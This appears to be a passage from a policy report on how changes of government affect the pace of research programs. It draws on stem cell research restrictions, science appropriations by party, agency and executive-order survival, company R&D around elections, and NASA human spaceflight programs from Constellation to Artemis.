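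Some governments went further and restricted the research itself, whoever paid for it. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as constrained, including Germany, Japan, Italy and France, and 34 as flexible. The constrained countries produced 11% of the world's hESC papers but 28% of other stem cell papers from the same years and 25% of RNAi papers. Germany produced 4% of hESC papers, 8% of other stem cell papers and 7% of RNAi papers, and Japan produced 4%, 9% and 10%.

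These gaps are far larger than any in the same counts for the United States, and they fit the prediction that a prohibition slows a field more than a limit on one funder does. The evidence is only suggestive, because Vakili and colleagues gave each country one label for the whole period, and a country whose public wants a strict law may also have fewer scientists who want to do the work.

### Who replaced the missing federal support

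States pledged the most money. California, Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin all authorized funds for hESC research or facilities. Vakili and colleagues cite a figure of $250 million for 2007 alone, almost three times what NIH spent on the field in the following fiscal year. New Jersey was the first state to distribute research grants, in December 2005, but Furman and colleagues note that only a limited part of the approved state money had been awarded as grants by 2007.

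State money therefore came too late to start the US recovery, which was visible in 2004, but it probably helped sustain the recovery. Vakili and colleagues divided the states into those that began funding in 2005–2006, those that began in 2007–2008 and those that never did. Publications in the three groups followed similar trends until about 2007. Output then rose steeply in the early-funding states and declined in the states without funding. The later-funding states fell behind, then recovered once their money arrived.

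California ended up with 30% of US hESC papers and Massachusetts with 12%. Both states were already strong in biology, which may be why they chose to fund the field, so the funding may not explain all of their growth.

Donors and companies moved faster. Furman and colleagues estimate from public pledges and corporate spending that private money roughly matched public money in the years after 2001. At least half a dozen institutions, including Harvard, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, received pledges of more than $10 million each. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The institute distributed nearly $1.8 million in grants in 2005 and $15.6 million in 2009, part of it from a five-year, $25 million agreement with the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

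Only well-connected universities could raise such sums, so the shortfall averaged about 33% at the 25 top-ranked US universities and 46% at other US institutions. The top universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. The rest started to fall behind in 2001 and had made up only part of the loss by 2007. In interviews by Furman and colleagues, the rule appeared to matter most at institutions that relied heavily on federal grants.

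US scientists could also get around the rule by working with foreign partners, whose laboratories could use newer lines. In the citation data, papers by all-US teams fell the most. Papers that US and foreign scientists wrote together fell in 2001 but showed no significant effect after that. Vakili and colleagues found foreign co-authors on almost 30% of US hESC papers. From 2002 to 2010, US hESC scientists worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

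Moon and Cho attribute this collaboration to the restriction, especially in derivation, where 26 of 37 US papers had foreign co-authors. Their own counts weaken this argument, because 10 of the 14 US hESC papers from 1998–2001 already had foreign co-authors, a higher proportion than in any later period. Thomson had worked with Israeli scientists for years, and the few laboratories that could grow hESCs were in several different countries. The policy may have steered US scientists toward permissive countries, but it does not seem to have started their collaboration with foreign scientists.

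Foreign governments responded too. Vakili and colleagues quote a study of China, India and Brazil in which interviewees described US reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. The foreign response helped the field worldwide but made the US position look worse.

Substitution was easier here than it would be in most frontier technology programs, because donors could support the work one laboratory at a time. The field was also small and fashionable, and Furman and colleagues caution that replacement on this scale may be possible only in similar fields and for a select set of institutions. Scientists also spent time and money on duplicate laboratories and separate accounts, which paper counts do not measure.

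### What the 2009 reversal changed

If a restriction slows a field, lifting it should speed the field up, but there is little evidence that Obama's order did so. Furman and colleagues' data end in 2007 and Vakili and colleagues' in 2010, a year after NIH approved the first new lines, so neither study can measure the order's effect.

NIH's reported spending on hESC research did increase, from $88 million in fiscal year 2008 to about $306 million in 2019, an average rise of about 12% a year. But it had grown much faster under Bush's rule, from roughly $24 million in 2005, although NIH changed how it sorts grants into categories in 2008, so the 2005 and 2008 figures may not be comparable. NIH (2026) reports that it changed its method again for fiscal year 2025 and lists hESC research as a new category, so the next few years of data may not show clearly how the 2026 pause affects spending.

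*Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* reports that scientists also kept relying on a few of the lines Bush had approved, even after 2009. The paper disputes many commentators' explanation that this was a lasting effect of NIH's policy. Scientists in other countries, who had never been under Bush's rule, mostly used the same few lines. Thomson's lines were among the earliest available, and a laboratory that wants to compare its results with earlier work has a reason to use the same cells. If that explains the pattern, the 2001 cutoff affected scientists' choice of lines less than its critics believed, and there was less for its removal to undo.

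The effect of the reversal is harder to isolate because scientists had learned to make induced pluripotent stem cells from adult human tissue in 2007, two years earlier. By 2019 NIH was spending $563 million a year on the human version, nearly twice its spending on hESCs. Some scientists who might have taken up hESCs after 2009 chose the new cells regardless of the rules, and no obvious comparison field both lost its restrictions in 2009 and faced competition from the new cells.

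Research on human fetal tissue, a neighboring field that uses tissue from abortions, has gone through a similar cycle. According to Scientific American, a review board under the first Trump administration rejected almost every proposal it reviewed in 2020, and the Biden administration reversed those restrictions in 2021. Funding did not return to its old level. HealthDay's *NIH ends funding for research using human fetal tissue* reports $115 million in 2018 and $53 million, for 77 projects, in fiscal year 2024. NIH ended the funding in 2026.

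Scientists may have found substitutes for the tissue, as NIH argues, or may have decided against building careers in a field whose rules change with each president. The spending figures don't show which explanation is right, but under either one, lifting a restriction does not simply reverse the effect of imposing it.

### Papers and patients

The promised benefit of hESC research was treatments, but the studies of the US restrictions measure papers. Vakili and colleagues say that the effects on patents, licensing and drug development need separate research. Their result held when they weighted papers by citations, so the US papers were not merely numerous. But citations measure interest among scientists, and a paper can attract a lot of interest without bringing a therapy closer or even being correct. When the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk announced hESC lines matched to individual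 patients, US scientists feared losing their lead, but his claim turned out to be fraudulent.

ISSCR (2026) lists Phase III trials, usually the last stage before a company seeks approval, of treatments for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a drug-resistant form of epilepsy. It reports that the United States hosted nearly half of all trials of hESC-derived products in late 2024. ISSCR published these figures while arguing for continued funding, but they don't suggest that the 2001 rule drove clinical work abroad permanently.

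They don't show how much sooner the trials might have started either. A two-year delay in 2003 could have pushed back every later step, or it could have had no effect on when the trials began if the bottleneck was something else, such as learning to grow pure cells in large quantities or persuading regulators that the cells were safe. Estimating the effect on the trials would require a comparison group of treatments that faced the same technical obstacles without the funding restriction. RNAi drugs aren't a suitable comparison because they work differently and had their own problems, such as getting the molecules into the right cells.

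## Statistical studies of budgets, program survival and company research

The 2001 stem cell rule was one decision about one small field, so it can't show what changes of government usually do. Several groups of researchers have looked for a typical effect by pooling decades of data on many budget accounts, agencies, executive orders or companies. Pooling makes the result depend less on one unusual case. But no common measure of progress fits both a weapons laboratory and a cancer institute, so these researchers count dollars, closures or patents instead of measuring pace.

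### Which party spends more on research

In *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States*, Furnas, Fishman and colleagues (2025) compiled congressional appropriations for research from fiscal year 1980 to 2020. Congress allocates money by account, usually one paragraph of a spending law, and they identified 171 accounts in 27 agencies that fund science. They defined science broadly, including NIH, NSF, NASA and military research, but also the Bureau of Labor Statistics and policy evaluation by the Congressional Budget Office. For each account and year, they recorded the president's request, the figures in the House and Senate committee bills, and the amount Congress enacted.

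Furnas and colleagues' main model compares years of Republican and Democratic control, adjusting for the size of the total federal budget. The average account received about $150 million more a year when Republicans held the House and about $100 million more under a Republican president. Control of the Senate made no clear difference. The researchers think this is because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a spending bill usually has to attract both parties.

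Furnas and colleagues then added controls for inflation, unemployment, economic growth, the deficit, presidential election years and a few other variables. The estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant, which means that chance could plausibly produce gaps this large even if party made no difference. They prefer the simple model because they want to describe which party spent more, and it is a reasonable choice for that purpose. Estimating the effect of a change of government requires the controls, and with them the answer is uncertain.

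The sample also includes few changes of party control, despite having up to 7,000 combinations of account and year. The presidency changed parties only five times in the period and the House only four, so one unrelated event can drive the result. For example, Congress doubled NIH's budget between fiscal years 1998 and 2003 with support from both parties, but the model associates the increase with Republicans because they held the House throughout. All four House changes came at midterm elections, with the same president in office before and after, so the $150 million figure does not measure the effect of a change of government.

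The estimates are also large enough to call for caution. If all 171 accounts existed in the same year, an extra $100 million each would total $17 billion, or 8–14% of all research appropriations, which ranged from $120 billion to $225 billion a year in 2021 dollars. A few large accounts could produce most of this increase. Military research accounts each received over $1 billion more under Republican presidents, and gains of that size in 17 accounts would alone raise the average across all 171 by $100 million.

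Like the military, NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received significantly more funding under Republican presidents, while the Commerce Department's research accounts received less. Energy Department research tended to do worse under a Republican House.

Furnas and colleagues also checked whether party control changes what the government studies. They sorted $1.3 trillion in grants from 103 federal funders between 1952 and 2019 into broad fields such as engineering and biology, and found no substantial difference in each field's share of the money. This is good evidence that elections don't move money between fields such as physics and medicine, but the categories are too broad to show changes within a field, such as Bush's restriction on new stem cell lines.

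The data leave out spending from emergency laws, which matters for the comparison between parties. The 2009 stimulus, which a Democratic Congress passed and a Democratic president signed, gave NIH about $10 billion that the study doesn't count. The data also leave out tax credits and programs that Congress funds outside the yearly spending bills.

The model also compares periods of Republican and Democratic control, so it doesn't distinguish a new government's first year from its seventh. If every new government disrupted research for a year and then spent normally, the average for each party would hardly change.

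### What the White House requested and what Congress enacted

In Kellogg Insight's *Which Political Party Provides More Funding for Science* (2025), Furnas called that year's funding cuts "a really strong break" from decades of Republican support for science.

The break is clearest in the budget requests. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) puts the request for all federal research in fiscal year 2026 at $181.4 billion, 6% less than the year before. That total included $37.1 billion for the military that the White House expected a separate law to provide. Without that money, the request was about a quarter below the 2025 level.

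| Billions of dollars | 2025 | Requested for 2026 | Enacted for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military research and development | 143.7 | 143.2 | 148.6 |
| NIH | 47.0 | 27.9 | 47.5 |
| NSF | 9.1 | 3.9 | 8.8 |

The table leaves out the separate law. The White House asked to cut NIH funding by $19 billion, but Congress added almost half a billion dollars. Congress enacted about 6% of the requested NSF cut and rejected most of the proposed NASA cut.

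Republicans held the presidency, the House and the Senate, which should make it easiest for a new president to change policy, but the president met resistance within his own party. Zhang (2025), in *Where Congress is Splitting from Trump on Science Funding*, reported that the House committee's bill would have cut NSF by about 20%, while the Senate committee's bill, which had support from both parties, kept it almost level at $9 billion. The final figure was much closer to the Senate's.

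Congress found it easier to protect total budgets than to protect how the money was divided. According to AIP, the final bill barred NSF from cutting any of its research directorates by more than 5% from the 2024 level. But according to Widder's commentary, NSF's accounts show the biology directorate 27% below 2024, which would break the limit if both descriptions are right.

Researchers also had to wait for the money. APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026) reported that by mid-April NSF had awarded 613 grants in the fiscal year, about a fifth of the usual number by that date, and about a third of the usual dollars. NSF made up much of the shortfall by the end of the year, so a study ending in April would have exaggerated the loss, and one using only the appropriation would have missed most of it.

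For fiscal year 2027 the White House again asked for deep cuts. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) describes a 10% cut to non-defense spending, which includes most civilian research, and a 42% increase for defense. The House committee again proposed something in between. Its bill for the science agencies, which passed 32 to 28 on party lines, would cut NSF by 20%, or about $1.75 billion, but the total by only $670 million, according to ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts*. The bill would therefore mostly shift money between agencies.

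Neither side has won yet. The current stopgap, which expires on December 11, passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Harvard's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026). By November 30 Congress had not finished its regular spending bills, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that another stopgap was the most likely outcome. The White House has suggested one lasting until March 31. If Congress agrees, funding will stay at 2026 levels for half of the fiscal year, with no deep cut but no increase for projects that need to grow.

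### How long agencies, programs and orders survive

Ending one program can damage a technology more than trimming many. Kaufman's 1976 study of 421 federal agencies found that only 27 had closed, which fit the once common view among political scientists that governments almost never end anything. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman had looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973. The sample therefore left out any agency that opened and closed between those dates, which biased it toward agencies that lasted.

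Lewis started again with 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed, or 59%. (The article says 62%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

Survival studies usually estimate a hazard rate, the probability that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 100 agencies are open at the start of a year and four close during it, the hazard rate that year is 4%. The agencies in Lewis's data had an average hazard rate of about 3.8% a year over a combined 6,550 agency-years. Researchers can include agencies that were still open when the data ended, which they couldn't do when calculating an average lifespan because nobody knows yet how long those agencies will last.

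Lewis then estimated how much various circumstances multiply the hazard. The estimates below come from the first of the article's two main models.

| Circumstance | Yearly hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The president belongs to a different party from the president in office when the agency began | 1.7 |
| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | 2.0 |
| The country is at war | 2.6 |
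| A new administration has just taken office | 1.2 (weak evidence) |
| Congress, rather than the president, created the agency | 0.5 |

If an agency had a 3% chance of closing each year under a friendly president and a 5% chance under an unfriendly one, its chance of closing within a four-year term would rise from about 11% to about 19%, though it would still probably survive. The danger is greatest when control passes completely from one party to the other. Lewis's second model, which estimates this case separately, implies that an agency created when one party had full control faces 2.8 times the hazard of closing when the other party has full control.

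The lower hazard for agencies that Congress created fits the veto-player prediction that laws protect programs better than executive orders do. But Congress may choose to put agencies into law when they already have broad support, so the lower hazard doesn't prove the prediction.

These numbers are less useful for judging frontier technology because Lewis excluded educational and research bodies, such as the National Institute of Mental Health and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A few agencies with a scientific role remain in the data, including the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress and closed in 1995. But the study doesn't show whether laboratories are more or less at risk than other agencies.

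Closing an agency also does not always end its work. Lewis counted an agency as closed if it had a new name, a new place in the government and a changed function, even if many of its staff kept working. When Republicans took Congress in 1995, they targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. They abolished the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its work. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its people and functions moved to the third target, the US Geological Survey, which survived. Lewis's method counts both the Bureau and the Service as closed, although only the Bureau's closure ended much research.

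In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell avoided part of this problem by following programs rather than agencies. They tracked spending on federal domestic programs that began between 1971 and 2003 and compared the party make-up of the Congress that created each program with that of later Congresses. Programs were more likely to end or lose funding as the party make-up of Congress became less like that of the Congress that created them.

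This result is closer to the question, because technologies are usually funded through programs. It also points to Congress, so a change of president alone may matter less than the turnover in congressional seats that often comes with it. However, the study excludes military programs, and with them much of the government's largest spending on new technology. The programs it covers range from farm loans to school grants, and research programs may respond differently.

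Between 1989 and 2012, British ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and the replacements did no better than the agencies they replaced. This weakens the suspicion that new governments mostly cancel programs because they are failing rather than for political reasons. But the finding may not apply to frontier technology, since agencies that issue licenses or run prisons have little in common with a delayed rocket program.

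Most executive orders survive changes of president, even though they should be the easiest thing for a new president to undo. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, used survival analysis to argue that an order's lifespan depends both on how a president issued it and on the politics that followed. For example, Thrower expected orders issued while the president's party controlled Congress to be less moderate, and therefore more likely to be revoked later. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, extended the analysis to orders issued from 1937 to 2021 and found that later presidents never revoked about 75% of them.

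The manuscript *Between Two Fires* finds less stability because it also counts smaller changes. Presidents revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 but altered half in some way, including by amendment. They changed fewer orders when they faced a hostile Congress or high public disapproval.

Few of these changes come in the first year of a new government. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's 364 orders in 2001 (about 7%), Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009 (3%), and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017 (4%).

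A revocation isn't always a change of policy either. In 1986 Reagan issued one order that revoked more than 360 others, about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data. The White House said the revoked orders were obsolete or inactive. The main effects are weaker when the analysis excludes Reagan's order.

Lowande and Poznansky found that presidential orders were about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked if they immediately moved, released or repurposed government property or personnel. When the White House changed parties, the new president tended to revoke mainly orders whose effects could still be stopped. Revoking an order to lease land for oil drilling, for example, can't undo the extraction that has already happened. By the same reasoning, the next president would gain little by revoking an order that hands a laboratory over to a company or publishes secret data, so such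 an order should outlast one that tells an agency to write rules.

### Company research before elections

Companies pay for most research in the United States, and they may react to an election before the government changes. Two studies that tested this seem to contradict each other.

Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *What Affects Innovation More*, used patents in 43 countries to separate the effect of a policy from the effect of uncertainty about future policy. They used national elections to mark periods of uncertainty. Which policy was in place made no difference to patenting on average, but patenting fell significantly around elections. The drop was largest for influential patents and in industries that rely heavily on innovation. To check that elections were the cause, they also looked at close presidential elections, where the result is hard to foresee.

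In *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, Atanassov, Julio and Leng studied US companies' research spending when their home states elected governors. The law fixes the election dates, so companies can't influence the timing. States vote in different years, so the study could compare companies facing an election with others in the same national economy. Research spending was 4.6% higher on average in election years. The increase was larger before close elections, in politically sensitive industries and where companies faced more competition.

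One possible reason for the contradiction is that the studies measure different stages of research. Companies spend on research first and patent the results later, if at all. A company could hire more scientists in an election year and also hold back a patent application until it knows which rules will apply to the product. Both results would then be right, and the fall in patents would partly reflect delayed applications rather than delayed discoveries.

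Another possible reason is the kind of election. A national government controls patent law, most research grants and trade. A governor mostly affects state taxes, local regulation and state contracts, and a company that dislikes the result can expand its laboratory in another state. A company may therefore be free to respond to the opportunities around a governor's election but have reason to wait when a national election threatens its whole market.

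The companies also differ, since the US study covers one rich country with deep capital markets, while the 43-country study includes places where an election can put contracts and property at risk. The US results also match the theory that uncertainty and competition can both speed up an investment that wins a company a larger share of a future market. Building a factory offers less of this advantage. Julio and Yook (2012) found that companies across 48 countries cut ordinary capital investment by 4.8% on average in election years.

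The difference in measurement seems the most likely explanation, but neither study can confirm it because neither follows the same projects from research budget to patent. Both studies find modest effects. A company that spends 4.6% more in one year out of four, and doesn't cut back afterward, spends about 1% more over the whole cycle. Even a 5% shortfall in results would put a field that doubles its output every two years less than two months behind.

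Both studies examine elections rather than changes of government. They include elections that the incumbent won, and the uncertainty they measure ends when the winner is known. Neither was designed to estimate what happens when a new government cancels a grant program or imposes a new rule. The finding that policy made no difference on average comes closest to such an estimate, but an average across 43 countries can include policies that helped research in some countries and hurt it in others.

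### Money, pace and hidden cancellations

Suppose a government runs 100 research programs at $100 million each, and a new government ends three of them and divides the money among the rest. The remaining 97 programs gain about 3% each, which probably changes little, while three technologies may stop altogether. A regression on total spending would show no effect, because the total and the average across the 100 programs are unchanged.

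The survival studies can have a similar problem. If a field has 40 programs, an increase in the yearly hazard of closure from 3% to 5% means one more closure every year or two, which leaves most of the work intact. If a single program supports the whole field, the same increase is a much larger risk to the technology. The average hazard doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Funding and research pace can even move in opposite directions. Bush's 2001 rule allowed the first federal grants for human embryonic stem cell research, so it would appear as a funding increase in a budget study. Yet Furman and colleagues found that US output fell short of the expected level in the following years.

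Furnas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily link appropriations to particular scientific results, partly because the same dollar matters much more in some places than in others. NSF supports LIGO, a pair of observatories in Louisiana and Washington state that made the first direct detection of gravitational waves in 2015. The White House proposed closing one of them in its 2026 request. The Senate committee's bill set aside at least $49 million to keep both running, according to Zhang, which is about half a percent of NSF's budget. Physicists rule out local noise by checking that widely separated detectors pick up the same faint signal, so losing one site would have reduced LIGO's value by much more than half. In a study of 171 accounts, the closure would have appeared as a very small change in one of them.

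## Case histories and audits: US human spaceflight since 1989

Averages over hundreds of budget accounts are little help in understanding a unique program such as the US effort to send astronauts beyond low Earth orbit, the region a few hundred kilometers up where the International Space Station flies. In theory, few technologies should be more exposed to a change of government, because NASA runs the program, Congress pays for most of it, and the work takes far longer than one presidency. New presidents have redirected the program several times since 1989, but some of its longest delays came while the policy stayed the same.

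### Goals and landing dates by president

A 2021 review by Eccles, Guidi and Rathjen for the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the government on space engineering, traces this history up to Joe Biden's first year. The table's earlier rows follow that review, and the later rows draw on NASA's announcements and GAO's *NASA* (2026), an audit of the agency's major projects.

| President | Goal | What Congress did | What ended | Moon landing date |
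|---|---|---|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush (1989–1993) | Space station, permanent Moon base, then Mars | Balked at a cost of $500 billion over 20–30 years | The Moon and Mars plans | No firm date |
| Bill Clinton (1993–2001) | A cheaper space station, with Russia as a partner | Came within one House vote of ending the station | Earlier station designs | None |
| George W. Bush (2001–2009) | Moon, then Mars | Wrote the goal into law in 2005 | A reusable rocket and two crew vehicles for the station | 2020 |
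| Barack Obama (2009–2017) | New technology, then an asteroid by 2025 and Mars in the 2030s | Ordered a heavy rocket and kept the Orion capsule | The Constellation Moon program | None |
| Donald Trump (2017–2021) | Moon, then Mars | Gave the rocket and capsule more than he requested, and the lander less | The asteroid mission | 2024 |
| Joe Biden (2021–2025) | Unchanged | Kept funding the Moon program | No main part of the Moon program | 2024, then 2025, 2026 and mid-2027 |
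| Donald Trump (2025– ) | Moon landing and a Moon base | Rejected most of a 24% cut to NASA | An upgraded rocket stage; NASA also paused a lunar space station | Mid-2027, then early 2028 |

The first change of government in the table did little damage because Bush's Moon and Mars plans had never got past the concept stage, and NASA had spent only $115–130 million on them.

The space station program wasted far more money, but mostly for reasons other than a change of party. NASA spent $11.2 billion (in 1995 dollars) on earlier versions of the station between fiscal years 1985 and 1993, and overruns grew with each redesign meant to save money. Republicans held the White House for nearly all of that time, so such a change can't explain the waste.

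### Constellation before the cancellation

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003. Investigators recommended retiring the remaining shuttles as soon as possible, and in January 2004 George W. Bush announced that NASA would retire them once it had finished the International Space Station, then return to the Moon by 2020. The Constellation program began the following year and included a crew rocket (Ares I), a much larger cargo rocket (Ares V) and the Orion capsule.

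NASA first aimed to fly crews to the International Space Station on Ares I in 2012. By early 2010 the target had slipped to 2015, according to the hearing record *Key Issues and Challenges Facing NASA* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 2010). The program was therefore three years behind schedule before the White House canceled it.

A funding shortfall was part of the problem. For fiscal year 2009, Congress authorized $20.2 billion for NASA but appropriated $17.8 billion, 12% less. An economic stimulus law added $1 billion, but only some of that was for exploration.

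GAO auditors also found in *NASA*, a 2009 report on Constellation, that the program lacked a sound business case, meaning firm requirements, mature technologies, a preliminary design, a realistic cost estimate, and enough money and time. They advised NASA to postpone a major design review until it had a sound business case.

In May 2009 the Obama White House asked a committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, to review the human spaceflight program. *Space in transition* (Davis 2016) recounts that the committee called the program's trajectory "unsustainable." On the existing budget, neither Constellation nor any alternative would reach the Moon until well into the 2030s, if ever. With another $3 billion a year, Constellation could get there in the mid-2020s.

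Obama's advisers had a reason to welcome the Augustine panel's conclusion. Lori Garver, who led the NASA transition team and became the agency's deputy head, wanted NASA to buy more flights from private companies, and a nonpartisan panel's support would make a change of course easier to defend. But Augustine had served on similar panels under presidents of both parties, and GAO had already reached much the same conclusion. Constellation was failing before the new government took office, which makes it a clear case of selection.

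### The 2010 cancellation and the rescue

Obama's budget request of February 1, 2010, included no funding for Constellation over the next five years. NASA had spent $9.1 billion on the program, and ending it might cost another $2.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *NASA invests in science, not human spaceflight* (2010). White House officials said that even a substantial increase in funding would not get astronauts to the Moon until 2030, a more pessimistic estimate than the committee's.

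The request replaced Constellation with research on engines, fuel depots in orbit and other technologies, and offered companies $6 billion over five years to develop spacecraft that NASA could rent. Few people had known about the plan in advance. Doug Cooke, the NASA official in charge of exploration programs, learned of it from a newspaper five days before the release.

In the spending law for fiscal year 2010, Congress had already given NASA $3.47 billion for exploration and barred it from using the money to cancel or significantly change the program's contracts without further legislation. NASA therefore had to keep paying for rockets that the president wanted to abandon.

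Obama's party controlled both chambers, but the opposition came from both parties. Richard Shelby, a Republican senator from Alabama, where NASA develops its rockets, and Bill Nelson, a Democrat from Florida, where it launches them, fought for parts of the program. In April Obama offered a compromise that would keep Orion as an emergency return vehicle for the station and have NASA finish designing a heavy rocket by 2015. Congress instead directed NASA to adapt Orion for flights to the region around the Moon and to start work immediately on a heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), using the existing Constellation contracts.

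The outcome fits two of the theoretical predictions. The president could not end a program against the wishes of Congress, and contracts spread across several states gave members of both parties a reason to save it. The plan Obama proposed in its place fared worse. Congress never funded its technology programs and gave private crew flights less money than he had requested.

### What NASA lost and what it reused

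Eccles and colleagues put the loss from canceling the two Ares rockets at $4.85 billion, about half of what NASA had spent on Constellation. The items they list separately include $1.7 billion for an upper-stage engine, $349 million for its test stand and $445 million for the only test flight of an Ares prototype. NASA stopped work on the engine and the stand just before engine tests were due. The flight succeeded, but engineers could no longer apply its results to the rocket it was meant for.

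Orion, the ground systems and many of the contracts survived. After the change, NASA also had one rocket to develop instead of two, and did not have to solve a vibration problem in Ares I. But the old contracts restricted the new designs, which suited the new missions less well.

Whether canceling Constellation delayed a Moon landing depends on what would have happened otherwise. NASA now aims to land in 2028. With another $3 billion a year from Congress, Constellation might have landed in the mid-2020s, which would mean the cancellation delayed a landing by about three years. On its existing budget, Constellation would have landed well into the 2030s, which would mean the cancellation saved several years. Both comparisons assume that the committee's forecasts were right and that the 2028 landing happens on time. The committee's forecast with extra money was probably optimistic, since every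 large exploration project NASA had started since the 1980s had run late. Nobody knows whether a President McCain would have asked for the $3 billion.

### Orion's changing job

Orion has the clearest record of repeated redirection, starting with its origin. The capsule grew out of the Orbital Space Plane, which was meant to carry crews to the space station until Congress canceled it in 2004.

| When | Who decided | Orion's job |
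|---|---|---|
| From 2004 | Bush | Carry crews to the station first; an upgraded version would go to the Moon years later |
| February 2010 | Obama | None |
| April 2010 | Obama | Bring crews home from the station in an emergency |
| Later in 2010 | Congress | Carry crews to the region around the Moon |
| Obama's later years | Obama | Visit a boulder that a robot had brought from an asteroid |
| From 2017 | Trump | Carry crews to lunar orbit for landings |
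| 2026 | Trump | Dock directly with the landers, in a different lunar orbit |

Because of these changes, NASA kept parts of the design for Orion's station version and never added all the upgrades planned for the Moon version. As a result, Orion, unlike the Apollo spacecraft, can't carry enough propellant to enter and leave a low lunar orbit. Partly for that reason, NASA planned the Gateway, a small station in a higher lunar orbit that Orion could reach. Without the Gateway, the landers have to make up for Orion's limited propellant.

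Orion flew without a crew on a test flight in 2014 and around the Moon on Artemis I in 2022. Four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II and splashed down on April 10, 2026, according to NASA's *Artemis News and Articles*. That was 22 years after the Orion program began.

Eccles and colleagues say that each new destination added cost, caused delay or limited what Orion could do, but that nobody can fully measure the effect. Their account of the design choices rests partly on the experience of two of them, who had worked at NASA on Constellation and its successors.

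The best measurements cover the later years, and they suggest that much of the delay was unrelated to changes of government. Before NASA starts to build, it commits to a cost and schedule, called a baseline. It set Orion's in 2015, five years after the rescue. According to GAO, Orion's crewed flight came three years later than the baseline date, and development cost about $3.5 billion more than the promised $6.8 billion. The White House changed hands in 2017, 2021 and 2025, and each new president kept Orion.

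The last seven months of delay, from September 2025 to April 2026, cost $261 million, or about $37 million a month. At that rate, a decision that delays a program of this size by a year could waste more than $400 million, even if NASA scraps no hardware.

### The $19 billion estimate

Eccles and colleagues estimate that NASA spent at least $19 billion over 30 years on development programs that were later canceled. They attribute about $7 billion of that to changes in administration or congressional direction. The $7 billion averages about $230 million a year, a little over 1% of NASA's 2009 appropriation.

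The $7 billion is not a measure of what changes of government cost. The losses that the review itemizes come to almost exactly that amount:

| Canceled program | Loss | When and why it ended |
|---|---|---|
| X-33, a prototype for a reusable rocket | $1.5 billion | Early 2001, after cost overruns |
| X-38, an emergency return vehicle for the station | $485 million | 2002, because Congress considered its purpose too narrow |
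| Orbital Space Plane | $135 million | 2004, for the same reason |
| Ares I and Ares V | $4.85 billion | 2010, after Obama took office |

Only the Ares loss clearly followed from a change of government. The X-33 ended soon after Bush took office, but it was already over budget. Congress canceled the other two in the middle of Bush's presidency. If the itemized losses make up the $7 billion, changes of government account for $4.85 billion to $6.35 billion of it, or about a quarter to a third of the $19 billion.

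Even this range could be too high or too low. Some of the canceled work would probably have failed anyway, and the sum counts the full cost of each canceled project even though engineers learned from it. But the sum leaves out the cost of designs that survived in a worse form, like Orion's.

To show that disruption is costly, the review also cites Defense Department data on 176 large contracts between 1992 and 2011. Changes in the work caused 69% of the cost growth. On space contracts, a 1% change in the work raised costs by 1.13%. These figures support the point, but they include changes engineers requested to fix a design, so they don't measure the effect of politics.

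Eccles and colleagues consider the lost time worse than the lost money, but do not estimate how many years NASA lost. In a footnote, they admit that nobody can always predict what would have happened without the disruption, and that the result "could have been better or worse." Their case that changes of government slowed NASA therefore rests on judgment rather than a comparison with an undisturbed program.

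### Commercial crew, a change that helped

The commercial crew program, under which NASA buys trips to the International Space Station from private companies, came out of the same 2010 budget that canceled Constellation. It extended an idea from the previous administration, which had signed contracts with SpaceX and Orbital Sciences in 2008 to deliver cargo. Eccles and colleagues consider both changes improvements because they cut the cost of reaching the station and ended US dependence on Russian spacecraft.

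SpaceX first carried NASA astronauts in 2020, nine years after the last shuttle flight, and had flown 12 crewed missions for the agency by March 2026. The 2020 flight came five years after the expected date for Ares I, but that date had slipped from 2012 to 2015 between 2005 and 2010. Five years of work had brought the first Ares I flight only two years closer, and at that rate it would have happened in about 2022. This crude extrapolation suggests that the change did not slow the return of US crewed flights and may have sped it up. Congress delayed the return by giving commercial crew less money than the president had requested.

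Boeing, the other company in the program, has done much worse. Its first crewed flight, in 2024, had thruster failures and helium leaks, and the capsule came home without the astronauts. NASA has since canceled two of Boeing's planned missions and changed another to carry only cargo. Both companies worked under the same policy and the same presidents, so the gap between them comes from engineering and management. That gap is at least as large as any delay in this record that can be traced to a change of government.

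### Artemis, a program that survived

Trump's first administration started Artemis, the current Moon program, and in 2019 told NASA to land by 2024. By the end of that term, NASA had signed agreements with foreign partners, contracts for the first parts of the Gateway, and contracts with three companies competing to build the lander. Biden kept the program and, at first, the 2024 date. Artemis was the first US Moon program since Apollo to survive a change of party in the White House.

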